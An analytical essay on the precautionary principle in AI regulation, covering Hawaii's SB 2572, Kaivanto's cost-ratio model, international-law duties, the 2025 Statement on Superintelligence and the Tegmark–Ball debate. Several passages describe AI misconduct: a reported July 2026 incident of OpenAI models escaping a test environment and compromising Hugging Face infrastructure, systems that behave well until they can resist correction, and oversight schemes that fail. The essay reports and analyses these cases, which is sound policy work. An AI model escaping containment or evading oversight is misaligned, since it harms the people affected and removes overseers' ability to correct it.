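Gabbard's Senate Bill 2572, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii Legislature, 2024), would have created a state office to regulate AI "in accordance with the precautionary principle". Nobody could have deployed an AI product in Hawaii without first giving the office "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety". The preamble cites open letters from 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also mentions more immediate dangers such as bias and cyber-attacks.

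The bill's definition of the principle covers the three parts that Manson distinguished and adds a burden of proof:

| Part | Wording in the bill |
|---|---|
| Harm condition | "a substantial possible risk to health, safety, or the environment" |
| Knowledge condition | regulation is required "even if the supporting evidence is speculative" |
| Burden of proof | innovators must show that an innovation "does not cause harm" |
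| Remedy | "preventive action" and regulation; for AI products, no deployment without proof of safety |

This is almost exactly the strong version that Sunstein described to attack it. The drafters left out his remark about high costs and added the word "substantial", which could mean that the harm would be large or that it is fairly likely. The first reading fits better with a clause that accepts speculative evidence. No maker of cars or kitchen knives could meet the burden of proof, because both products sometimes cause harm.

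The bill's later clauses are milder. The office would have considered each product's potential for harm, its autonomy and the importance of its use, and demanded more proof of safety for riskier products. It would also have had to balance innovation with public safety. These clauses resemble proportionality, but even the least risky AI product would have needed some proof of safety.

Douglas Murdock, the state's chief information officer, opposed the bill at a Senate hearing on 15 February 2024. In *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (Murdock, 2024), he warned that its broad definition of AI could stop many low-risk uses, since phones, cars and household appliances already contain AI. He doubted that Hawaii could find enough experts to staff the office, and expected that companies would have to update their filings monthly, weekly or even daily. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies,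 gave spam filters and product recommendations as further examples and complained that it was unclear what would count as affirmative proof.

Murdock's example of cars shows how the paralysis objection applies. Automatic braking might fail and cause a crash, but withholding it would expose drivers to crashes it could have prevented. The bill still gives officials a clear instruction, because it places the burden of proof only on people who introduce something new. But it lacks a reason for treating the risks of a product differently from the risks of doing without it.

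As a remedy, the state attorney general's office proposed defining "safe" as a judgement that considers the level of risk, the level of harm and the potential benefits. Automatic braking could then have qualified for approval because it prevents more crashes than it causes. The amendment would have kept the requirement for advance approval but replaced the strong version of the principle with the weighing of risks that Sunstein recommends.

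Both committees deferred the bill on the day of the hearing, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024). The House rewrote its companion bill to create a working group on AI guidelines, and the last action listed in LegiScan's *HI HB2176* (2024) is the bill's referral to the finance committee the next day. Gabbard tried again in January 2026 with Senate Bill 2923, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same definition and proof requirement. Fukumoto (2026), in *We Can And Should Do Better Next Session On AI*, reports that committees deferred all of that year's bills for a broader AI framework. In July 2026 the governor signed a different bill, also titled *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act.

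Gabbard's bill would have done little about superintelligence even if it had passed. The proof requirement applied only to deployment, so unless the new office wrote further rules on development, a company could have trained a dangerous system without proving anything. A deployment rule would have come too late if the system escaped human control during training or testing. A company outside Hawaii could also have avoided the requirement by not offering its system there.

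### Trial without error

Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* attacked the 2024 bill with an argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky criticised the demand for "trial without error", under which people may try something only if they know beforehand that it will not go wrong. He argued that people could then do nothing at all, since they rarely know in advance how a new thing will turn out. An indirect effect is that people try fewer new things when trying becomes more expensive, so existing hazards go on causing harm that a new invention might have prevented. The article's examples of AI's possible benefits include faster development of medicines and self-driving cars.

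Wildavsky's direct conclusion differs from the paralysis objection. Sunstein argues that restrictions carry risks of their own, whereas Wildavsky argues that knowledge of safety comes from experience. If a law forbids the experience until someone has the knowledge, no product can ever qualify. That does not follow for the Hawaii bill, because developers could have gathered their evidence from laboratory tests or from use in other states, much as drug companies test a medicine on volunteers before selling it. But Wildavsky's indirect conclusion still applies, as the drug lag illustrates.

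In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a broader case against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that it would discourage people from developing and adopting AI, and so hold back economic growth and social progress. In a passage that Druzin and colleagues quote, they say they object to unnecessary barriers that arise because policymakers exaggerate the dangers or overlook existing rules that could deal with them, but not to regulation as such.

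Thierer's permissionless innovation would reverse the burden of proof. He defines it as the idea that the law should generally permit experiments with new technologies unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society, and that people can deal with any other problems later. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares the precautionary default to a red light and his own to a green one, though he accepts that many hybrids lie between them. He would treat algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty". According to Reason, product liability and other existing laws already cover most uses of AI.

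Thierer's rule has the same parts as a precautionary principle: a harm condition (serious harm to society), a knowledge condition (a compelling case), and a remedy (some restriction on the invention). He and Gabbard therefore disagree about how much evidence a restriction requires and who has to supply it. Someone who accepts Thierer's rule could still support a ban on superintelligence if they found a compelling case that it is dangerous.

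### Errors that people survive

Druzin and colleagues argue that humanity "might only have one opportunity" to get AI right, because people might never regain control of a system more intelligent than they are. They contrast this with slower dangers such as climate change, which allow some trial and error. People can learn from an error only if they survive it with enough power to do things differently, so Wildavsky's argument for dealing with problems later fails for errors that cause extinction or a permanent loss of control.

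The danger of extinction cannot justify the Hawaii bill's proof requirement for most of the products the bill covers. If a spam filter deletes the wrong message or a shop's website recommends the wrong shoes, the harm is small and the company can correct the program. A death caused by a self-driving car cannot be undone, but engineers can investigate the crash and make later cars safer. For such products the dispute is about how much harm is acceptable while people learn, and testing or liability may be enough.

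It is also uncertain how well the reply applies to superintelligence. Developers build increasingly capable systems and can learn from the failures of the weaker ones. That will help little if AI improves itself too quickly for people to react, or if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that self-improvement might slow down and stop, but think it imprudent to rely on this. The reply is therefore stronger if progress is sudden than if early failures resemble later ones.

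### Kaivanto on precaution and innovation

Castro and McLaughlin want an "innovation principle" to replace the precautionary one. European companies have promoted a milder principle of the same name since 2013, under which the European Union should fully assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. The European Commission has adopted it, though some critics see it as a way to neutralise precaution. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* finds that governments can at least partly overcome the tension between the two principles. The economist Kim Kaivanto argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that the weak versions of the two are compatible and only the strong versions conflict.

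A regulator can make two mistakes, stopping a safe innovation or allowing a harmful one. Kaivanto weighs them using signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. The decision depends on the ratio of their expected costs:

R = (P(safe) × cost of wrongly stopping) / (P(harmful) × cost of wrongly allowing)

When R is very large, the regulator should give a green light without waiting for more evidence. When it is very small, the regulator should give a red light at once. In between, the best policy is an amber light, which means waiting, monitoring and letting the evidence decide. With invented figures and a fairly weak safety test, three AI products might come out as follows:

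| Product | P(harmful) | Cost of wrongly stopping | Cost of wrongly allowing | R | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 1% | 10 | 1 | 990 | Green |
| Medical chatbot | 10% | 100 | 500 | 1.8 | Amber |
| System that might escape control | 10% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | Red |

The quality of the test determines how wide the amber range is. In the table, harmful products score on average one standard deviation higher than safe ones on a test for danger, so no realistic score would be low enough to justify allowing the third product. If the gap were five standard deviations, the regulator could set a pass mark that about 86 per cent of safe products would meet but only about one harmful product in 21,000. Better safety science can therefore replace a red light with a test that developers have some chance of passing.

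Strong versions of the precautionary principle do not allow this kind of trade-off. Some people hold that no economic gain could justify the loss of a single species, and Taleb and his co-authors treat extinction as infinitely bad. Kaivanto reads Castro and McLaughlin's innovation principle as the opposite of this position, since it gives hardly any weight to speculative harms. If either cost is infinite, R is zero or infinite and the evidence makes no difference. The table shows that finite costs can also lead a regulator to a red light.

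The weak versions are compatible largely because Kaivanto defines them that way. Both require a full count of the losses on each side, so they are two possible results of the same calculation, and a critic could say that neither principle adds anything to it. Kaivanto partly accepts this and calls precaution a "patch" for a habit of scientists. By convention, many scientists report an effect only if a result that strong would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when no effect exists, however great the loss from missing a real danger. If they reported full probabilities instead, policymakers could weigh the losses themselves and would not need the precautionary principle.

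Kaivanto also argues that deciding whether precaution is due requires specifying the precaution. Each measure would cause its own losses if it turned out to be a mistake, and its side effects make a red light harder to justify. A reporting rule and a ban addressing the same danger could therefore have very different values of R.

The method is harder to apply to general-purpose technology. Many governments use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under supervision for a limited time and at a limited scale. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes work well for specific uses of AI, because the limits keep the possible damage within the amber range. Sandboxes do not suit general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses and therefore estimate the costs of a mistake. The same problem affects any value of R for superintelligence, and Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute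 the figures. Rough figures may still be enough in an extreme case. In the third row of the table, R would remain below 0.01 even if wrongly stopping the system cost ten times as much.

### The claimed duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues do not ask legislators to adopt a precautionary principle, because they think states already have one. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability but generally agree that it is above zero.
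2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It began in environmental agreements, but governments and courts have extended it to public health and consumer safety.
3. The principle obliges states to act. The Rio Declaration uses the word "shall", and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, the duty to take proper care. It held that this duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
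4. The right to life imposes a similar duty. Human rights law binds states and not companies, but a state must also protect people from dangers that companies or natural disasters create.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The fourth step matters most in practice because human rights courts and committees can hear complaints, whereas it might be hard to find a tribunal for a complaint based on precaution alone. One obstacle is a 1998 case about police protection, in which the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to someone's life. The risk of extinction from AI would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on broader interpretations of the duty to protect life. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must respond to "reasonably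 foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. It later considered threats from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European court has also applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.

In these precedents, people knew that reservoirs can flood and that seas were rising, and were uncertain only about when the harm would occur and how bad it would be. With superintelligence, they are uncertain whether this kind of disaster can happen at all. The committee also explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Extending that endorsement to AI relies on an analogy that human rights bodies have not yet considered.

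The analogy may be unnecessary, however. The people who build these systems have issued so many public warnings that a government could hardly call the danger unforeseeable. If the threat is reasonably foreseeable, the right to life requires some protection whether or not precaution is a general principle of law. Enforcement is a more serious problem. Druzin and colleagues regard the right to life as customary law, which binds every state, but neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, has accepted the jurisdiction of an international human rights court.

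### Doubts about the principle's legal status

The second step is the most disputed. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeal judges said that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel ruling on genetically modified crops found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The tribunal that linked precaution to due diligence in 2011 spoke only of "a trend" towards customary law. Druzin and colleagues report these doubts in their footnotes but treat the principle as well established in their main text. Their position gains some support from a 2024 opinion in which the same tribunal said that states "must apply the precautionary approach", but that opinion concerns greenhouse gases that pollute the sea.

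A reversed burden of proof is even harder to derive from existing law. In its 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in question. Druzin and colleagues concede that a reversal lacks sufficient international support, but they still recommend that states keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, including any threat of extinction. In support, they quote the *World Charter for Nature* without its limiting clause, as Sunstein did. Their recommendation, which is close to Gabbard's bill, is a proposal for new law.

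### Cost-effective measures

Opponents of regulation often appeal to costs and benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and large while there is no agreement that it threatens humanity, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be "cost-effective", which means achieving a goal as cheaply as possible, and does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. Kaivanto reads the same words as requiring a net benefit.

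The difference matters for a ban. If the goal is to halve the risk of extinction, licensing and testing might be the cheapest way to do it. If the goal is to eliminate the risk from superintelligence, a ban may be the only measure that could work, and therefore the cheapest. A government cannot choose between these goals by using cost-effectiveness in the sense that Druzin and colleagues prefer. It has to ask how much people would lose under each measure, which brings back the comparison of costs and benefits.

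To argue for giving that comparison less weight, Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein, who supports special precautions against catastrophes, and the European Commission, whose guidance says that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". But both Sunstein and the Commission still take costs into account, so neither supports a precaution regardless of its cost.

### A duty to act and a duty to ban

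If all five steps succeed, states must act on the risk of extinction, but they have considerable freedom to decide how. In the European cases, governments had to make rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities, and a licence allows the activity to go ahead. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. They also write that AI's benefits are "too great for us to forgo its development", which suggests that they do not intend a general ban.

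The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, requires each state that joins to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI if the state considers them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States only have to consider a ban, and the duty covers uses of AI, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prevent people from building it.

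A duty to ban also depends on the premise that no lesser measure would adequately protect human life. If licensing, testing and supervision cannot prevent a superintelligent system from escaping control, the right to life could require states to stop companies from building one. But a rule about scientific uncertainty cannot establish that these measures would fail, because that is a claim about the limits of safety engineering. A supporter of the ban might again cite the Rio Declaration and argue that uncertainty about whether licensing would work is no reason to postpone a ban. Under the Declaration, the ban would still have to be cost-effective, and its supporters would have to show what it achieves that licensing would not.

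International law may be more useful to a government that has already decided on a ban. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. If a state banned superintelligence and restricted imports to enforce the ban, it could cite this ruling in its defense against a trade complaint, and it would not have to show that most experts expect a catastrophe.

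## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: a ban until safety is agreed

Druzin and colleagues claimed that governments have a duty to regulate AI but left the form of regulation open. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports it. It was published on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

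The statement is a petition, meant to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In March 2023 the institute had made a more specific demand, for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, another open letter called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, places it between the two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The 2025 statement names a remedy but leaves the details to legislators.

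### What the signatories would prohibit

The prohibition covers development, whereas the Hawaii bill covered only deployment. A ban on development would address the danger that a system escapes from its developers during training. But it would also make evidence of safety harder to gather, because nobody could build a superintelligent system even to test it.

The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch announcement, uses a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all". A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not run a company might meet only the looser definition. Under either definition, the signatories mean to leave ordinary AI tools alone, and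 the preamble begins by praising such tools.

Nobody can know in advance exactly how capable a new system will be, so a law would have to stop developers before they reach the forbidden level. Mowshowitz takes the text to forbid any action that has a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He adds that people who think superintelligence is many years away should expect such a rule to have little effect until then. That was a reasonable reply to sceptics in 2025, but it becomes less reassuring as AI improves, because more projects will have a substantial chance of producing superintelligence.

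The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, told the institute that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". He presumably means that developers could go ahead once they had met the two conditions. Under the statement, however, the prohibition is "not lifted before" they are met, so it could remain in place afterwards.

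### Scientific consensus

The first condition requires scientists to agree that the development of superintelligence "will be done" safely, not merely that it could be. They would therefore have to judge whether companies will follow the safe method, which depends partly on competition and law, subjects in which computer scientists have no special expertise. The system must also be controllable, so a benevolent superintelligence that nobody could switch off would not qualify.

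The text leaves open which scientists count and how many must agree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, most respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent. That majority is not a consensus on safety, since a researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent probably does not think superintelligence will be safe.

Supporters also disagree about how safe is safe enough. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through malfunction or misuse. No car or medicine meets that standard, and the European Commission's guidance on precaution warns against aiming for zero risk. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things, because never building one would also have major downsides.

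The Rio Declaration does not accept a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse for postponing protection, while the Statement keeps the strictest protection in force until there is agreement. A fairly small group of qualified doubters could therefore prolong the ban, and people who oppose superintelligence for other reasons would have a motive to encourage them. Developers would have a motive to announce a consensus before one existed.

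### Public buy-in

The second condition requires consent, and it would apply even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. It reflects the signatories' varied motives. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, described these a month later in a debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared a loss of control that would threaten national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who agree on little else, both worried that workers would come to depend on handouts. Some religious leaders thought that superintelligence would harm human dignity. Safety research alone would not satisfy all these people, because a perfectly controllable system could still make workers dependent.

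Consent matters because, as Shue argued about climate change, people have less right to gamble with others' lives than with their own. But consent alone does not protect people, because the public might want a dangerous system.

In an American poll that Hardin reports, 64 per cent of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he apparently got by subtracting the 5 per cent from 100. This doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent could include people who are undecided, or who want more regulation but don't oppose superintelligence. The poll also leaves out people in other countries, who would share the risk.

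A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, citing fire, the printing press, cars and television among the doubtful cases. Most technologies never needed to meet them because they could not have killed everyone. The ban still poses a difficulty, because people often come to accept an invention by using it, and nobody could use superintelligence until the ban was lifted.

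### The Statement as a precautionary principle

The table compares the Statement with two earlier texts that put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

| | Wingspread (1998) | Hawaii bill (2024) | Statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any activity | AI products | Superintelligence |
| Harm condition | Any threat to health or the environment | A "substantial possible risk" to health, safety or the environment | Dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction |
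| Knowledge condition | Cause and effect may be partly unproven | Speculative evidence is enough | None given |
| Remedy | Unspecified precautions | No deployment without proof of safety | No development without consensus and consent |

The Statement has by far the highest harm condition of the three. Even economic obsolescence, the mildest danger in the preamble, would affect most of humanity. Yet the preamble lists extinction last, after losses of freedom, dignity and control and risks to national security. Supporters who rely on the whole list, rather than on extinction alone, have more reasons for a ban, but critics can more easily find harms of similar size that a ban could cause, such as a long delay to new medicines.

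The lack of a knowledge condition is a more serious gap. The preamble says only that the companies' plans have "raised concerns", which may rest on strong evidence or on none. Supporters have filled this gap differently. Russell relies on the developers' own warnings that their technology might cause extinction. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, had already invoked the precautionary principle by name, as a rule requiring positive proof of safety before real-world deployment. Their version applies whenever such proof is missing, while Russell's also requires evidence of danger.

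### Thierer's charge and Castro's

Thierer called the Statement a plain call for the precautionary principle, and he is right about the burden of proof. He objects that if governments base policy on the worst cases, the best cases will never come about, an argument that appears in the Mercatus Center's summary of his views, *Permissionless Innovation*. In his book of the same name, he predicts that precaution as a general attitude would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. Those predictions fit the Hawaii bill better than the Statement, because a ban on one future technology would leave most innovators free. The loss of the best case is a fair objection to both, but the loss would be permanent only if the ban never ended.

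Daniel Castro, who had earlier proposed an innovation principle with Michael McLaughlin, made a different case against a ban in *The Dispatch* in December 2025. According to a summary by his think tank, ITIF, he argues that proposals for a ban "rest on speculation, not evidence". He describes today's AI systems as powerful tools, not autonomous threats. He argues that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the American economy and national security, and he would rather audit high-risk systems and monitor incidents. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* also reports that he compares a ban to "unilateral disarmament" and sees AI as a form of knowledge, which a government can no more outlaw than mathematics.

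The charge of speculation can concern either when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) raised the timing objection when it called claims that superintelligence was imminent "speculative and technically disputed" and warned that they could distract leaders from more certain problems. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says more bluntly that nobody can ban what does not exist. Progress since then has weakened the objection about timing but not the one about danger, because superintelligence could arrive soon without being dangerous.

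Castro's description of the danger of current AI has aged badly. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were acting outside the limits their developers had set, which is hard to reconcile with calling them mere tools. Still, the incident gives some support to Castro's preference for incident monitoring, because people survived it and OpenAI disclosed it to European regulators. Monitoring works as long as people can still respond after the first serious incident.

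Castro's forecasts are speculative too. Nobody has observed what happens to science under a ban on superintelligence, and the Statement would allow the tools he credits with breakthroughs in medicine and materials. His argument about national security is stronger if only one country adopts the ban, though the signatories did not ask for a ban in only one country.

Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security official who supports the Statement, replied to this way of thinking in *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also published in The Dispatch. He concedes that nobody knows whether AI that matches human experts at most tasks is possible or whether people could control it, but he thinks this uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. His argument is close to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and has the same limitation.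 It answers people who would do nothing until the danger is proven, but Castro also favors taking action, and the argument does not show that a ban is better than audits.

### Whether the paralysis objection applies to a rule for one technology

Sunstein's objection succeeds against a rule that covers every risk, because such a rule also covers the risks of obeying it. The Statement covers only superintelligence, so the ban cannot contradict itself in this way. Even if Thierer is right that the Statement is precautionary, it does not follow that it is incoherent.

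Supporters still have to explain why superintelligence should bear a burden of proof that most inventions do not. If they answer that nobody should build anything before proving it safe, they have adopted the strong version, and the same objection applies. Tegmark's answer is narrower. He thinks people were right to learn from their mistakes with fire and cars, but that some technologies are so powerful that even one mistake is too many. He says hydrogen bombs are already treated this way, since nobody may buy one on the condition that they can be sued for any harm later. This answer exempts almost all other technology, but it assumes that superintelligence is also too powerful to risk one mistake, which his opponents deny.

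A rule for only one risk can also result from the selective attention that Sunstein described. The Statement's preamble lists the dangers of superintelligence but none of the dangers of a ban. One way to test for this bias is to apply the Statement's two conditions to the ban itself. A ban might meet the condition of public buy-in, at least in the United States. It would not meet the condition of broad scientific consensus, because scientists do not broadly agree that governments could enforce a worldwide ban safely. Supporters can reply that a ban needs less proof because a mistaken ban is easier to correct than extinction. That is a good reason to hold a ban to a lower standard, provided that people could end it.

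### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Tegmark in November 2025. Tegmark opened by arguing that anyone who rejects it must think companies should be allowed to build superintelligence without a consensus that they can control it, and even if people do not want it. That conclusion is hasty, because a person can oppose a ban and still favour other rules, as Ball does.

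Ball's first worry was that a legal definition of superintelligence would include systems he did not think would be inherently dangerous. He imagined one that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up science and surpassed every human lawyer and programmer. He expected such a system by about 2030.

#### Drug approval

Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to convince independent experts that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, as drug companies must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He argued from the case of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, including missing limbs. A ban on medicines that cause missing limbs would be a poor response, since the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators require the company to measure all the side effects and show that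 the drug's benefits outweigh them.

Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system, not a ban. He added that regulators do not usually ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker has to show that parts such as the turbines meet detailed technical standards, not that the plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write similar standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that before a company may start building a nuclear power plant, it must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

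These comparisons support different remedies. A drug company may make an unapproved drug and test it on volunteers, so drug approval is a model for restricting the release of AI, while the Statement would restrict its development. The reactor is a closer match because permission comes before construction. Tegmark's comparison with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, is closer still. Governments restrict these experiments because the experiments themselves are hazardous. Tegmark regards AI that improves itself as the digital equivalent.

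Ball also objected that a licensing body would not limit itself to catastrophic risks. He said he would not worry about the outcome if the nine Supreme Court justices had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, although he would not support such a law. But he argued that a panel that included unions and other interest groups might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. That would meet much of Ball's objection, but it would leave out most of the concerns in the Statement's preamble and lose the support of many signatories.

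#### Liability and tail risks

Ball thought companies should generally be free to release new technology unless they act recklessly or with gross negligence, and that courts should make them pay for any harm. When Tegmark asked whom they would pay if everyone were dead, Ball agreed that liability does not help in that case. Liability also fails in less extreme cases. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small part of their losses. Ball accepted that the risk of such unlikely but enormous harms is a classic reason for governments to act in advance.

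Ball would take precautions outside the AI model, though. To prevent an engineered pandemic, a government can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, without regulating the AI model that designed them. This is a sensible precaution against misuse by people, but it does much less against a system that escapes control, which might cause harm in a way nobody had thought to prevent. Ball responded to that danger by saying he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen.

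Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90 per cent if governments do nothing, while Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Even Ball's figure is about 33 times Compton's limit of three in a million. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Ball could accept this and still oppose the ban if he thought the ban would do more harm. He does think that licensing makes tyranny more likely, by leaving a small group in control of the technology.

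Shapira, who moderated the debate, concluded that the two disagree on policy because they disagree on these probabilities, and that they would propose similar rules if they agreed on a probability of 25 or 40 per cent. This seems only partly right, because Ball's doubts about definitions and about who would run a licensing body do not depend on how likely disaster is.

#### Rules before the system exists

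Ball wants standards to be based on experience. People build a technology and use it widely, courts deal with the harms, and governments later turn the lessons into formal rules. In his view, officials who write standards without that experience tend to make them unrealistic and burdensome. He expected the process to take a decade or more for AI. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might arrive after superintelligence, Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes."

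In an interview with Robert Wiblin two months earlier, Ball had taken the possible arrival of superintelligence seriously and compared good policy to crossing a river by feeling the stones. The comparison holds only if society can recover from a mistake. On the other hand, Tegmark's reactor rule does not show that governments can write good standards without experience, because engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown from the known behaviour of fuel, pumps and valves. For superintelligence, legislators could now specify the outcome to avoid, but not the tests that would show a system avoids it.

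### If safety can be shown only by building

Ball's most important objection to the Statement is that the ban would prevent anyone from meeting the conditions for lifting it. The argument has three steps:

1. The ban ends only when scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe.
2. Scientists cannot agree on this without studying a superintelligent system, or at least large parts of one.
3. The ban forbids anyone to build such a system.

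If all three are true, the conditional ban is permanent. Ball told his critics online that his concern was the "until proven safe" clause, and that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed the drafters added the clause as a concession to people like Ball.

Wildavsky's complaint about "trial without error" has the same structure. It failed against the Hawaii bill because developers could still test products in the laboratory, but the Statement covers laboratory work too. A government could exempt approved researchers, but Ball foresees that this would create a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide cartel of governments, with the sole right to develop the most powerful technology in existence. Licensing several independent groups would reduce that danger but increase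 the number of places from which a system might escape.

Supporters of the ban can deny the second step by appealing to evidence from weaker systems, to theory, or to staged tests.

#### Evidence from weaker systems

The Statement allows people to build and study AI below the level of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues already draw conclusions from such systems. They note that users can easily trick current models into producing output that developers tried to prevent, and argue that if developers cannot solve this easier problem, they are not ready for the harder ones.

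Tests on weaker systems provide stronger grounds for keeping a ban than for lifting it. Suppose researchers think a control method has a 50% chance of working on a superintelligent system. Suppose also that any method that works on superintelligence will work on weaker systems. If the method fails on a weaker system, they can rule it out. If it succeeds, their confidence depends on how often methods that would fail on superintelligence pass the easier test.

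| Chance that a bad method passes the easier test | Confidence in the method after it passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% |

Scher and colleagues expect the top of the table to be closer to the truth, because they think the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, success with weaker systems will provide little evidence about superintelligence. Even the bottom row leaves a 1 per cent chance that the method fails, far above any limit proposed for particle colliders.

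#### Theory

Physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe before anyone switched it on, so the second step is not true of every dangerous technology. But the physicists had well-tested theories and evidence from billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, and AI researchers have no equivalent of either.

Researchers can still make some calculations in advance. Tegmark and three MIT students modelled a popular proposal called recursive scalable oversight, in which people use an AI system they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one, and so on. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92 per cent of the time. This result supports keeping a ban, but a better proposal might produce a figure that supports lifting it. Any such figure depends on assumptions about how well one system can supervise another, and nobody could check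 those assumptions for the most capable systems without building them. A mathematical proof would have a similar weakness because it would apply to a description of the system, and researchers would still have to show that the real system matches that description.

#### Tests in stages

Developers could also increase a system's abilities in small steps and continue only after each version passed its tests. Drug trials similarly begin with a few volunteers, and laboratories that study dangerous germs follow stricter rules as the danger rises. The Statement permits such steps up to the threshold of superintelligence, so developers would have to rely on prediction only for the last one. If that step is small, the systems just below the threshold should be a good guide to those beyond it.

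This plan could go wrong in two ways. Containment might fail during a test, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026 with systems well short of superintelligence. The steps might also stop being small if AI begins to improve itself faster than people can examine the results. The Future of Life Institute has since turned its attention to that second possibility. In September, its policy director asked for limits on recursive self-improvement (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*). Such limits would make staged testing more informative by giving researchers time to study each version before the next one arrived.

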